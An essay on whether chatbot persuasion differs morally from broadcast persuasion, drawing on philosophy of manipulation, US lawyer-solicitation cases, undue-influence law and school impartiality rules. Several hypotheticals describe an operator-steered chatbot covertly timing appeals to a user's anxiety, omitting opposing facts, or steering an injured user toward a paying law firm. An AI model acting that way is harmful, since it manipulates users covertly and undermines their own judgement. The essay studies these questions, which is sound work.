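# Whether one-to-one conversational influence differs morally from broadcast persuasion

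## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A persuader can send one message to many people at once or talk with one person at a time. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The comparison between the two kinds of persuasion has become practical because a single company can now use chatbots to hold millions of private conversations in a day. The question is whether influence through such a conversation differs morally from influence through a newspaper, a broadcast or an advertisement.

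Suppose a city newspaper prints a columnist's argument for raising property tax to pay for more buses, and forty thousand subscribers get the same words. One subscriber's retired mother owns a house and lives on a small pension, and the subscriber wonders how her mother would pay the higher tax. The columnist doesn't address this. Two days later the paper prints a letter from a homeowners' association disputing his figures, and a neighbour who has read both tells her which she believes.

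Suppose the woman asks a chatbot about the tax instead. It gives her the columnist's argument. She types that her mother could not pay, and it replies that under the proposal retired owners can put off payment until they sell the house. She types that the buses she sees are half empty, and it gives her passenger figures for the morning routes. After ten minutes she supports the tax. Nobody else has read the exchange or spoken for the other side.

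The column is broadcast persuasion, meaning influence through one message that is sent to many people and that others can also see and answer. The chat is one-to-one persuasion, meaning influence through an exchange with a single person in which each turn responds to what that person said. These are the ends of a range, and much real campaigning falls between them. A mailshot arrives with the woman's name at the top, but everyone on her street gets the same text. A radio phone-in is a conversation with one caller that thousands overhear. A targeted advertisement puts a prepared message in front of a narrow group chosen from personal data, so the sender has adapted to her but cannot reply to her. How closely a message fits the individual can vary independently of how many other people can see it.

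*One-to-One and One-to-Many Dichotomy* (Balbi and Kittler, 2016) describes how the media scholar John Durham Peters set Socrates, in live dialogue with one pupil, against the sower of the Gospel parable, who scatters seed widely and has no control over the harvest. The terms "one-to-one" and "one-to-many" probably began with engineers discussing telephone and radiotelegraph links in the early twentieth century. Balbi and Kittler planned to divide Western history into eras in which one form or the other prevailed, but gave up because they could not fully separate the two in any period they looked at. In classical Athens, for example, a proposed law went up on a white board in the central square, citizens discussed it face to face, and the assembly then debated it and voted. Because the two forms overlap, anyone who draws a moral line between conversation and broadcast has to say where it falls.

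### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers often treat rational persuasion as the respectable way to change someone's mind. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) give four conditions that are jointly sufficient for it: the persuader gets someone to adopt an attitude, the persuader does this only by giving reasons for the attitude, the other person adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. They also argue that rational persuasion can itself be wrong.

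McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, applies the definition to an argument for higher taxes, and it is easy to apply to the woman and the buses too. "Persuade" is a success word, so if she puts the newspaper down unmoved, the columnist has only tried to persuade her. The chat did change her mind, so it meets the condition that persuasion must bring about the change.

The condition about giving only reasons excludes false claims as well as threats and bribes, because Mitchell and Douglas count something as a reason only if it is a fact that actually supports the attitude. If the chatbot made up the city's plan to let pensioners defer payment, it gave her no reason on that point, however well the reply addressed her worry. The same applies to a columnist who invents figures.

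She must also change her mind because of the reasons she was offered. McKenna imagines someone who hears the case for higher taxes, does some research, and is convinced by different reasons. The person who made the case has not rationally persuaded them. Similarly, the woman might come to favour the tax because the chatbot was patient and kind when she mentioned her mother. A transcript would look much the same whether the reasons or the kindness changed her mind, so this condition is hard to check from outside.

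The columnist plainly intends to influence his readers. He need not know that this particular reader exists, because Mitchell and Douglas treat every member of an intended audience as an intended target.

Influence that fails to meet one of the four conditions is not automatically bad. McKenna's example is a film about factory farming with hardly any narration. The film-makers state no reasons, yet a viewer who changes her mind about farming after watching it is responding rationally to what she saw.

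One influential account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was moving her. Coercion differs from manipulation on this account because a threat is made openly. Lying is only one way of being covert. Suppose a bus company pays the chatbot's operator to win support for the tax, and the operator has the chatbot bring up hospital trips whenever the woman sounds anxious about her mother. Every sentence she reads may be true, but she does not know that anyone is steering her, or how. A columnist paid by the bus company could also hide his interest, but he could not time his message to her anxiety.

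According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation damages autonomy, a person's capacity to form beliefs and choices by her own reasoning. Autonomy has two parts: competence, the ability to think a choice through and act on it, and authenticity, which means that on reflection she would endorse her values and reasons as her own. The damage is to the process of deciding, so it occurs even if the tax is a good idea and her mother ends up better off. Susser and colleagues do not claim that manipulation is always wrong, since a large enough benefit might outweigh the harm, and they allow that an influence can be more or less manipulative.

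Definitions of manipulation written with AI in mind are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) emphasises deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. Both describe influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement, often by staying hidden.

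However, the same act may be both rational persuasion and manipulation. McKenna describes a philosopher who summarises the arguments around a favourite view in a plain, impartial-sounding style but slants the selection. This philosopher is clearly being manipulative, but may still count as engaging in rational persuasion. The same would be true of a chatbot that gave the woman only true reasons for the tax and, on its operator's instructions, left out every fact against it.

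Both definitions also include intention, and it is far from clear that a chatbot has any. The simplest solution is to look at the intentions of the people who build or deploy it. An operator who instructs a chatbot to promote the tax intends both to change people's minds and to use the chatbot's means of doing so, much as the columnist intends both with a column. A chatbot that favours the tax because of something in its training that nobody chose is a harder case. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion for this reason. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, although Google did not intend the model to convince him of this. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* goes further and proposes a concept of manipulation that does not require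 intention, under which the algorithm itself is the manipulator. The older definitions arguably still apply if a developer knows that a chatbot favours one side and leaves it that way, but they do not apply as they stand if nobody knows.

### Six features that might make the moral difference

The most obvious difference between the two versions of the tax story is responsiveness. The chatbot answers the woman's own objection. This may help her by letting her challenge the weak points of the case, but it may also wear her down, because the chatbot always has another reply.

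Personalisation means adapting what one says to information about the individual, whether the persuader had it beforehand or learned it in the conversation. Personalisation and responsiveness can each occur without the other. A targeted advertisement uses information about the recipient but cannot answer her, whereas a phone-in guest may answer a caller's point about bus timetables while knowing nothing about the caller. Susser and colleagues contrast older advertisements, which stayed in place as people drove past, with digital platforms that keep learning about each user and adjusting accordingly.

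A rival voice is a source that puts the opposing case to the same person in time to affect what she concludes. The newspaper reader got one from the letters page without asking, whereas the chatbot user would have to look for one. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, gives an example of why this could matter even when everybody argues honestly. Someone faces two camps with opposite advice about diet, each with factual and scientific arguments that she cannot weigh. Her choice between them may depend on something as minor as which camp reached her first.

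Privacy from outside scrutiny is about whether people other than the woman can examine what she was told. Anyone can look up the column a year later and check its figures. No one else can check the chat unless she shares it or the company gives them access. Even if her neighbour gave her the other side of the argument that same evening, a journalist or regulator still could not examine the conversation.

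Trust also matters, and it can deepen into dependence. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from an agent with intentions and understanding, even when they know it doesn't. As a result, people may confide more, defer to output that only resembles judgment, and even grieve when a software update changes a familiar companion. Burtell and Woodside cite a study in which users of the companion chatbot Replika moved fairly quickly to sharing intimate details. They also cite company figures from 2020 showing that another chatbot, Xiaoice, averaged 23 conversational turns a session, compared with nine in text conversations between people. McKenna makes a related point about human persuaders, which is that it is very difficult to separate the force of an argument from the force of the person giving it face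 to face.

Finally, one source may be speaking in a great many conversations, and in this respect the chatbot is closer to the newspaper than to the friend. If a thousand friends privately advised a thousand people about the tax, their advice would lean in different directions. A model has a disposition, a stable tendency in how it answers that comes from its developer's training and instructions. If that disposition leaned one way on the tax, it would push all thousand people that way, and none of them could see the pattern from her own chat. Burtell and Woodside worry that persuasion on this scale could change mass opinion quickly.

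A family doctor or an old friend can have all of these features except the last. Comparing a chatbot with a newspaper therefore mixes two comparisons, conversation with broadcast and machine with human being. Separating them requires the human cases.

### Three possible answers

One answer is that AI conversation differs morally from mass media in kind. This is right only if some feature or combination of features changes which moral rules apply, even when the size of the effect is held fixed. Suppose a column and an AI chat were equally accurate and moved equal numbers of people equally far. If the chat still called for its own rule, such as a ban on raising certain subjects with someone in distress, the two would differ in kind. Burtell and Woodside lean this way when they examine how AI could "qualitatively alter" people's relationship to persuasion.

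If the difference is one of degree, the same moral considerations apply to both kinds of influence but weigh more heavily for one than the other, so measured effects matter most. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Someone could accept this result and watch chatbots more closely than billboards without needing a new moral principle. But a larger effect is also compatible with a difference in kind, so experiments like this one cannot show which view is correct.

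The remaining answer is that the medium makes no moral difference of its own. The morality of the influence depends on whether the reasons are true, whether the persuader is hiding anything, and whether the person can make up her own mind. The wrong looks the same whether the bus company secretly pays the columnist or the chatbot's operator, and matched cases like these would count in favour of this view. A pair with matching conduct but different moral verdicts would count against it.

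### How experiments report the size of an effect

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that in US trials, a roughly six-minute conversation with a chatbot moved support by nearly four points on a hundred-point scale. Researchers give such results in either percentage points or standard deviations.

Real studies use hundreds or thousands of people, but four in each group are enough to show the arithmetic. Four people who have not talked to the chatbot rate their support for the tax at 30, 30, 70 and 70, an average of 50. Four similar people who have talked to it rate their support at 34, 34, 74 and 74, an average of 54. The effect is the difference between the averages, 4 percentage points.

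The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. It is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. In the group that did not use the chatbot, every answer is 20 points from the mean of 50, so the standard deviation is 20 and the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. If those answers had been 40, 40, 60 and 60, the standard deviation would have been 10 and the same four-point shift would have been 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare a study that used a hundred-point scale with one that used a seven-point scale, but it makes an effect look larger when people already agree.

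Percentage points can also describe the share of people who choose an option. If 50 in every 100 people would vote for the tax without the chatbot and 54 would after talking to it, the effect is again 4 percentage points, or four extra votes per hundred people. A four-point shift on a rating scale may not change any votes. If people vote for the tax whenever their rating is above 50, moving from 30 to 34 or from 70 to 74 does not change how they vote.

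## Why US law treats a lawyer's bedside solicitation differently from an advertisement

In the United States, a lawyer may buy a newspaper advertisement aimed at injured people, but may not walk into a hospital ward and ask one of them to sign up. Lawyers call the hospital approach solicitation, which means going to a particular person and asking for work. In the leading case, *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had to explain what difference the setting made, since the offer is much the same in print and at the bedside.

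In February 1974 an Ohio lawyer named Ohralik heard about a car crash eleven days earlier that had injured Carol McClintock, an eighteen-year-old he knew slightly. He called on her parents, then visited her in the hospital, where she lay in traction. He asked her to sign an agreement hiring him, and she said she would have to talk to her parents. Ohralik photographed the crash scene, hid a tape recorder under his raincoat and returned to the parents' house, where he worked out that the family's insurance would pay up to $12,500 each to Carol and her passenger because the other driver was uninsured. The parents told him that Carol had phoned to say he could go ahead. Two days later she signed the agreement in her hospital room, promising him a third of whatever she recovered.

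The passenger, Wanda Lou Holbert, was also eighteen and had not finished high school. Ohralik turned up uninvited on the day she came home from hospital, again with the recorder hidden, and said he had a "little tip" for her about the insurance. She told him she didn't really understand what was going on. He offered to represent her as well for a third of any payout, and she said "O.K." When he phoned the next day, her mother told him that they did not want to sue anyone or have him as their lawyer. He insisted that Wanda Lou had made a binding agreement, and the insurer would not release her cheque while he maintained this. Carol eventually dismissed him too. He sued her for breach of contract, and she settled by paying him $4,166.66, a third of her $12,500. Ohio's supreme court suspended him indefinitely, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the suspension without dissent.

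Ohralik argued that his visits served the same purpose as an advertisement. A year earlier, in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona* (1977), the Court had ruled that the First Amendment's protection of speech against government restriction covers truthful advertisements for routine legal services. Ohralik said that he too had told people about their rights and about a lawyer who could help, and that nobody had found that he defrauded or intimidated either woman.

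### What the Court thought was different about the bedside

The Court first considered pressure. Someone who reads an advertisement can act on it or turn the page, but a lawyer in the room may press for an answer on the spot. The listener experiences the speaker's responsiveness as pressure, because a visitor, unlike a columnist, waits for a reply, and refusing him takes some effort.

Pressure to answer immediately also leaves a person no time to call another lawyer and ask what he charges, or to sleep on the decision. This reason fits Wanda Lou's case better than Carol's. Wanda Lou agreed during a single visit, while Carol put Ohralik off and signed only on a later one, though in between he had spent time with the parents she wanted to consult.

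The Court's objection that a solicitation may be one-sided is weak taken alone, because advertisements are one-sided too and don't list a firm's cheaper competitors. But other firms can advertise in the same place, and the reader can show the advertisement to a relative.

At a bedside, by contrast, the Court saw "no opportunity for intervention or counter-education" by the bar, the authorities or people close to the client. In this report's terms, there is no rival voice. The usual free-speech answer to bad advice is good advice, but the Court thought that answer worth little when nobody else has a chance to give good advice. Wanda Lou's mother did intervene, but not until the next day, when Ohralik already had the "O.K." and was treating it as a contract. He later sued Wanda Lou too, and a court did not dismiss the case until January 1977.

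The remaining reason is that what happens during in-person solicitation is hard to prove. The Court wrote that such solicitation is "not visible or otherwise open to public scrutiny". Often the only witnesses are the lawyer and the client, who may have been too distressed to remember the details. The Court therefore let Ohio punish the solicitation itself, as a preventive measure, without proving that it had harmed anyone. There was a recording in this case, but Ohralik had made it and had started it only after sitting down. Wanda Lou testified that it left out his opening remarks about who he was and what he wanted. A recording that one side controls is weaker evidence than it seems, and the same is true of chat logs, although a user can at least read her own.

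Trust and personalisation also appear in the opinion. The Court described a professional "trained in the art of persuasion" approaching an injured or distressed layperson, who may trust him simply because he is a lawyer. Ohralik also got Wanda Lou to agree by using what he had learned from Carol's parents and telling her that Carol had already hired him. Of the features listed earlier, only scale plays no part, since Ohralik was a single lawyer soliciting clients from a single accident.

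### Motive, vulnerability and medium in the later cases

On the same day, in *In re Primus*, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a lawyer who had also approached a possible client. Edna Smith Primus worked unpaid for the nonprofit American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In 1973, newspapers reported that mothers in Aiken County, South Carolina, had to accept sterilisation to keep their publicly funded medical care. Primus advised some of the women at a meeting and later wrote to one of them, Mary Etta Williams, that the ACLU would like to sue the doctor on her behalf. South Carolina publicly reprimanded Primus, but the Court overturned the reprimand. The danger of misconduct had been enough to discipline Ohralik, but the state had to show actual misconduct by Primus because she was pursuing a political cause and stood to earn nothing.

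Besides having a different motive from Ohralik, Primus made her offer by letter rather than in person. The Court also relied on this difference, reasoning that a letter gave Williams time to deliberate and left a record that a regulator could read. Williams made her decision when she went to see the doctor about her sick child. She met his lawyer there and, at the lawyer's request, signed a release freeing the doctor from liability. That face-to-face persuasion looks more like Ohralik's than Primus's letter does, but it came from the other side of the dispute, and rules against soliciting clients did not cover it.

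The lawyers in the next two cases both wanted paying clients, so the cases help separate the effect of the medium from that of the motive. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court protected newspaper advertisements addressed to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), it extended that protection to letters aimed at people known to be in trouble. Shapero, the lawyer, wanted to send homeowners facing foreclosure a letter that said they might be about to lose their homes and urged them to "Call NOW, don't wait."

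Kentucky's bar called a lawyer's letters to homeowners facing foreclosure "*Ohralik* in writing". The Court replied that a homeowner is just as frightened when she reads a newspaper advertisement, which the state could not ban. What mattered was whether the medium made it likely that a lawyer would exploit her fear, and a letter can be put in a drawer. The Court admitted that a personalised letter carries a higher risk of deception, because the recipient may think that the lawyer knows her case better than he does. It suggested that states require lawyers to file such letters with an agency, which could check them and penalise abuses.

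Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that "personalized" form letters are designed to suggest that the sender knows about the recipient and cares about her. She also pointed out that other lawyers rarely see targeted mail, so a lawyer's concern for his reputation among them restrains him less. This second argument applies to both microtargeting and chatbots, because people who might object to the message do not see it.

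Whether a state may ban in-person solicitation depends on more than the medium. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Scott Fane, an accountant who had found clients by phoning business executives and arranging to meet them, a practice Florida banned. The Court noted that accountants train for independence rather than advocacy. Fane's prospects were also experienced people who already had an accountant, chose the time and place of the meeting, and felt no pressure to hire him on the spot. Florida had produced no studies, or even anecdotes, showing that such meetings did harm. The Court also listed benefits of conversation, few of which an advertisement provides: a buyer can size up the seller, ask questions, negotiate and explore how the service compares with others.

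Ohralik and Shapero had the same motive and approached people in similar distress, so the medium explains their different results. Fane, like Ohralik, sought paid work through live conversation, so the difference between their results must come from the listener's position and perhaps the speaker's training. Live contact seems to justify a flat ban only when the listener is vulnerable and the speaker profits from her answer.

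### Does the exemption for text messages fit a chatbot?

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes Model Rules on professional conduct. They are not law, but nearly every state takes some account of them, according to Ratnaswamy's *New ABA Ethics Opinion on Solicitation*. Model Rule 7.3 used to treat "real-time electronic contact" like a visit or a phone call. In August 2018 the ABA replaced this with a ban on "live person-to-person contact" when the lawyer's financial gain is a significant motive. Under the rule's official comment, such contact includes phone calls and other real-time visual or auditory contact that leaves no time for reflection, but not chat rooms, text messages or other writing that recipients "may easily disregard".

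Gleason (2018), in *Recent amendments to Rules 7.1 — 7.5 of the ABA Model Rules*, explained to Connecticut's chief justice why the ABA had dropped its ban on soliciting clients through real-time electronic contact. Someone reading a text or a tweet can pause before answering and feels less pressure to answer at all. The change grew out of work by legal-ethics specialists, including the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers' *Regulation of Lawyer Advertising Committee Supplemental Report* (2016). The association argued that a chat leaves a word-for-word log, and that people can ignore a message without the awkwardness they would feel in person or on the phone. It said nobody is "trapped" in a chat room with an aggressive lawyer. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 7.3 Solicitation of Clients* (2022 version) uses nearly the same wording as the ABA's rule, but the Kansas Courts' *Rule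 240 7.3* keeps the older ban.

Suppose a woman with a broken collarbone asks a chatbot how to sleep comfortably and mentions that she was in a crash. The operator has a deal with a law firm, so the chatbot tells her that she may have a claim and recommends the firm. She can close her laptop, come back tomorrow and reread every word. The ABA's reasoning about pressure and the existence of a record holds up well here, and the exchange is closer to the letter in Shapero than to the visit in Ohralik. If she were speaking aloud to the chatbot, the contact would be auditory and in real time, but it still might not count as person-to-person under a rule drafted with lawyers typing in mind.

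The claim that she can easily disregard the message is much less convincing. A text from an unknown law firm is easy to disregard because the recipient never wanted it. The woman asked for help, perhaps from a system that has helped her many times, so she is much less inclined to leave, even though she is just as free to. She is under no time pressure, but the conversation can resume every evening, and a test based only on whether she had time to reflect would miss that persistence.

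The woman with the collarbone started the conversation with the chatbot, but that didn't mean she agreed to discuss every subject it might introduce. Under the ABA's comment, a reply to a request for information is not solicitation, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave a good reason for caring who starts. A person who seeks out a lawyer has chosen the lawyer and the moment, has had a chance to talk to family or friends beforehand, and has decided whether to go alone. The woman chose the chatbot and the moment to ask a question about sleep. She could not have talked over a lawsuit with her sister beforehand, because she didn't know that one would come up.

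The Model Rule also exempts lawyers who approach relatives, close friends and former clients, because the ABA considers overreaching far less likely there. The rule thus treats an existing bond as a safeguard, presumably because the lawyer cares about the person or will at least have to face her afterwards. A chatbot's user may trust it as much as she would a friend, but the operator has no comparable bond with her, so the reason for the exemption does not apply. Justice O'Connor's lone dissent in *Edenfield v. Fane* suggests that this sort of trust may instead be dangerous. She argued that a lawyer's persuasive power comes from expertise as well as training in advocacy. If she was right, a chatbot that seems to know the law could overpower someone's judgement without Ohralik's insistence.

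### Giving people time after the conversation

The law can also address sales pressure by allowing the pitch and letting the buyer cancel afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, adopted its cooling-off rule for doorstep sales in 1972 after finding abuses that included salesmen lying to get inside the door, high-pressure tactics, and high prices for poor goods. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) records that, when the agency reviewed the rule, some commenters said people still sign contracts just to get a salesman out of the house. Under the rule, the buyer has until midnight on the third business day after the sale to cancel for a full refund, without giving a reason. The seller must tell her about this right and give her two copies of a cancellation form. The rule covers home sales of $25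 or more and sales of $130 or more at temporary sites such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds.

According to the FTC, its cooling-off rule applies even when the buyer invited the salesperson to make a presentation. Under the lawyers' rule, a reply to a request for information does not count as solicitation. The FTC's approach seems better suited to a chatbot that the user chose to open, since a salesperson can press too hard even when invited. But the cooling-off rule does not currently cover sales made entirely online, so it would not apply to a purchase agreed in a chat window.

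The law can also make lawyers wait before approaching potential clients, even by a letter that the recipient could set aside. The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers describes *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), in which the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a thirty-day ban on lawyers' letters to accident victims and their families. The Court did so to protect the recipients' privacy and the legal profession's reputation.

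Cancelling works for a sale because the sale has a date and the parties can reverse it by returning the vacuum cleaner and the money. Cancellation is much harder to apply to a belief. The newspaper reader's daughterly worry about the bus tax might fade over several conversations, so a three-day cancellation period would have no clear starting point. If the vote is a month away, she already has a cooling-off period, but if she votes that evening, she cannot take her vote back. Delay also helps only if she encounters another view in the meantime, and three more days with the same chatbot would not give her one.

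### From a rule about paid work to a moral judgement

These cases decide what a state may forbid, not what is morally wrong. The Constitution protects Shapero's use of capital letters, even though it may be a shabby way to write to someone who is losing her home. The ban on bedside solicitation applies to honest lawyers as well as to Ohralik, because the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Ohio to act on likely harm without proving any. This is partly because the speech was commercial, and American law protects commercial speech less than political speech, including a canvasser's. A rule that is acceptable for selling legal services might therefore be wrong for arguing about a tax.

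The rule's history also gives reason for caution. The Court conceded that the rule began as professional etiquette. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that Ohralik deserved punishment, but added that such rules most burden small practices and clients who don't already know a lawyer. He cited scholars who thought the profession had used them to keep recent immigrants out. He also noted that Ohralik's advice about the insurance was apparently correct and useful. Marshall objected to the circumstances and methods of the solicitation, and left room for a truthful, unpressured approach to someone fit to decide.

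The majority drew a similar distinction between helping and profiting. Ohio's rules would have let Ohralik tell both women about the insurance and advise them to find a lawyer, but barred him from using the information as "bait" for his own fee. On that reasoning, the moral objection rests largely on the lawyer's stake in the answer, not merely on the conversation being private. Such a stake would also matter in a column, as when the bus company pays the columnist.

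The law treats in-person solicitation and advertising as different in kind, since it can ban only the first outright. But the judges mostly justified this distinction by differences in degree, namely how hard someone is likely to press and how likely anyone is to find out. When those risks were lower, as with the executives Fane solicited, the Court struck down the ban. The cases therefore support a special rule for some private conversations, but they don't show that conversation in itself is morally different from print.

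## How clergy and teachers may influence people, and where the limits lie

Most societies accept a great deal of private, trusted and lasting influence. A priest may hear a woman's confessions for thirty years and change how she treats her husband, spends her money and thinks about death. A teacher spends several hours a day with children who believe most of what adults tell them. Few people think either does wrong merely by being close to the people they influence. This is a problem for anyone who objects to chatbots because their conversations are intimate, since the same objection would apply to the priest.

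Both roles have limits, however. English judges have ruled on some of them, in one dispute about a religious sister's fortune and another about a film on climate change.

### The sisterhood and the railway stock

*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) examines the 1887 case of that name. Miss Allcard was 26 when her priest, the Reverend Nihill, introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London. Her wealthy father died the same year and left her property. She joined in 1870, and as a full member she took a vow of poverty and accepted a rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave money and railway stock worth about £10,000 to Miss Skinner, the sisterhood's lady superior. Most of it went to charitable work, and Miss Skinner kept nothing for herself.

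Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, quotes the rule that a sister being reproved had to listen on her knees and remember that "the voice of thy Superior is the voice of God". Miss Allcard had also promised not to seek advice from outsiders without Miss Skinner's consent. When she spoke of leaving, Miss Skinner told her she was bound for life. She left anyway in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to get her gifts back.

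Miss Allcard's claim relied on undue influence, a doctrine that lets judges undo a gift or contract that someone made under another person's sway. A claimant can prove actual undue influence, such as coercion or fraud. Miss Allcard could not do this, because all the appeal judges thought that Miss Skinner and Nihill had behaved properly. But a court can also presume undue influence if the giver placed trust and confidence in the recipient and the gift is too large to explain by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Courts take that trust for granted between a religious adviser and a follower. The recipient then has to show that the giver acted freely, usually by showing that someone independent advised the giver first.

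The first judge, Kekewich, ruled against Miss Allcard. He thought she had received enough advice, because she had consulted her brother, a barrister. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not legal advice. Her appeal concerned two gifts of railway stock from 1874, and the appeal judges looked at her position when she made them. By then she was living under the rule about outsiders, so Miss Skinner could not rebut the presumption. Miss Allcard still lost, because two of the three judges held that she had waited too long by suing six years after she left the sisterhood. The third would have returned part of her property.

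Kekewich had remarked that Miss Allcard would have rejected any contrary advice as a temptation of the devil. Lord Justice Lindley replied that nobody had told her that her promise to give everything away was not legally binding, or that she could not recover the property if she left. He said it was impossible to say what she would have done had she known this. Lord Justice Bowen added that she was free to give her property to whomever she liked, and that the duty fell on the conscience of the recipient.

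The law therefore let Nihill go on preaching and Miss Skinner go on running the sisterhood, but to keep a large gift, they had to let someone else advise the giver first. Ohralik's bedside visits left his clients little time to hear from anyone else, while the sisterhood used a promise to keep other advisers away.

In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal set aside a gift of £297,005 from Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who shopped for him, provided his meals and visited him in hospital. The gift was about nine-tenths of his liquid assets. Nobody had kept other advisers away from him, he had raised the idea himself several times over a year, and the trial judge found that Osborn had put no pressure on him. But neither she nor her son, a former bank manager who helped to cash in the investments, told him how large the gift was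 or warned him of a tax bill of nearly £50,000. One judge quoted a textbook's remark that the problem in such cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

A chatbot does not normally ask its users to promise to avoid other advisers, which counts in its favour. But *Hammond* suggests that an operator could not always defend itself by saying that a user was free to seek advice elsewhere. If a lonely man talked to a chatbot every night for a year and then gave most of his savings to the company that runs it, a court might well ask who else he had talked to. It would be absurd to require him to consult others before changing his mind about bus fares, just as courts do not question small presents.

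Later judges have disagreed about whether the giver must follow the independent advice or only receive it. Requiring the giver to follow it seems wrong as a moral test, because a believer who hears the case against giving and gives anyway has used her own judgement. Allen also warns that asking about "ordinary" motives works against people of strong faith, whose motives for giving may be unusual but sincere. English society in 1887 was deeply suspicious of sisterhoods, and some of that suspicion may survive in the doctrine.

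Setting aside a gift, like cancelling a doorstep sale, returns property but cannot undo a belief. Ridge mentions an Australian who instead tried and failed to get compensation from the Catholic Church in Brisbane for false theological advice.

### The same film in a cinema and a classroom

The Education Act 1996 limits how teachers in England and Wales may influence pupils politically. Section 406 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that pupils who meet political issues at school get "a balanced presentation of opposing views". Julian Lewis, a member of parliament, traces these duties to 1986, when a group of peers led by Baroness Cox amended an education bill.

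The High Court case *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007) concerned *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which the former US vice-president Al Gore warns about climate change. Adults could watch the film in a cinema with no commentary. When the government sent it to state secondary schools, Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the court to declare this unlawful. According to a government leaflet, the education secretary had said that influencing children's opinions was crucial to changing the public's long-term view of the environment.

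The government accepted that the film promoted political views. Mr Justice Burton took "partisan" to mean roughly one-sided, but he distinguished promoting a partisan view from presenting one. For example, a history teacher may show a class Nazi propaganda if she discusses it properly. He also held that balance means fair and dispassionate treatment, not equal time as Dimmock had argued, so a teacher could mention the theory that the moon is made of green cheese only very briefly.

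Burton accepted that research strongly supported the film's main scientific claims, but he identified nine points on which Gore went beyond the evidence or the scientific consensus. Gore described what would happen to Manhattan and Shanghai if the sea rose by up to seven metres, but the melting would take millennia. He also said that Pacific islanders had already had to evacuate to New Zealand, but the court had no evidence of this. Most teachers could not have caught such points unaided. The education department's online guidance note for teachers did not deal adequately with any of the nine. During the case the department rewrote the note and agreed to send printed copies to schools. Burton therefore made no order against the department, although he said it would have broken the law without these changes.

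Gore's film was the same broadcast inside and outside schools, so the medium cannot explain why it needed a note in schools. The pupils were young and required to attend, and showing the film in class could suggest that the school endorsed Gore's politics. The remedy resembles the one in Miss Allcard's case, since schools could still show the film as long as a teacher was equipped to question it. But the department that wanted children to see the film also wrote the first note, and it took a parent and a judge to get the note corrected. A developer's warning about its own chatbot could have the same weakness.

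Under the Department for Education's guidance on these duties, *Political impartiality in schools*, updated in March 2025, teachers may tell a class that human activity is changing the climate without offering an opposing view, but they should be balanced about what governments ought to do in response. The department warns that a teacher can subtly promote a political view by presenting it as undisputed fact. A chatbot could easily do the same, since it can state a contested claim about property tax in the same tone as the boiling point of water. Teachers may sometimes share their own views, and the teaching union NASUWT, in its own *Political impartiality in schools*, treats this as a matter of professional judgement.

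The department leaves schools with a designated religious character free to teach the tenets of their faith. Lichten (2018), in *Religion and politics*, asks why religion gets this freedom when a political party could not run a school even if it paid all the costs. Openness about allegiance alone does not explain the difference, because parents would know what to expect from a school run by the Labour Party, just as they do from a church school. Such openness makes influence more acceptable, but English law does not treat it as enough where children and party politics are concerned.

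### When teaching becomes indoctrination

In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, Michael Hand sets out three plausible claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that moral education aims to get children to accept moral standards and believe them justified. The second is that reasonable people disagree about morality. The third is that teaching a standard as justified when reasonable people disagree about it is indoctrination. If all three were true, teachers could hardly give a moral education without indoctrinating children.

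Hand responds by denying that all moral standards are open to reasonable disagreement. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, he defines indoctrination as getting people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument, for example by bullying or charming them. He then sorts moral standards by the strength of the case for them. There are decisive reasons to keep promises and not to cheat, so a teacher may teach these standards directively, by trying to persuade pupils to accept them. The arguments about eating meat are inconclusive, so she should explain both sides and let pupils decide. Hand thinks that pretending a well-supported standard is controversial is close to deception.

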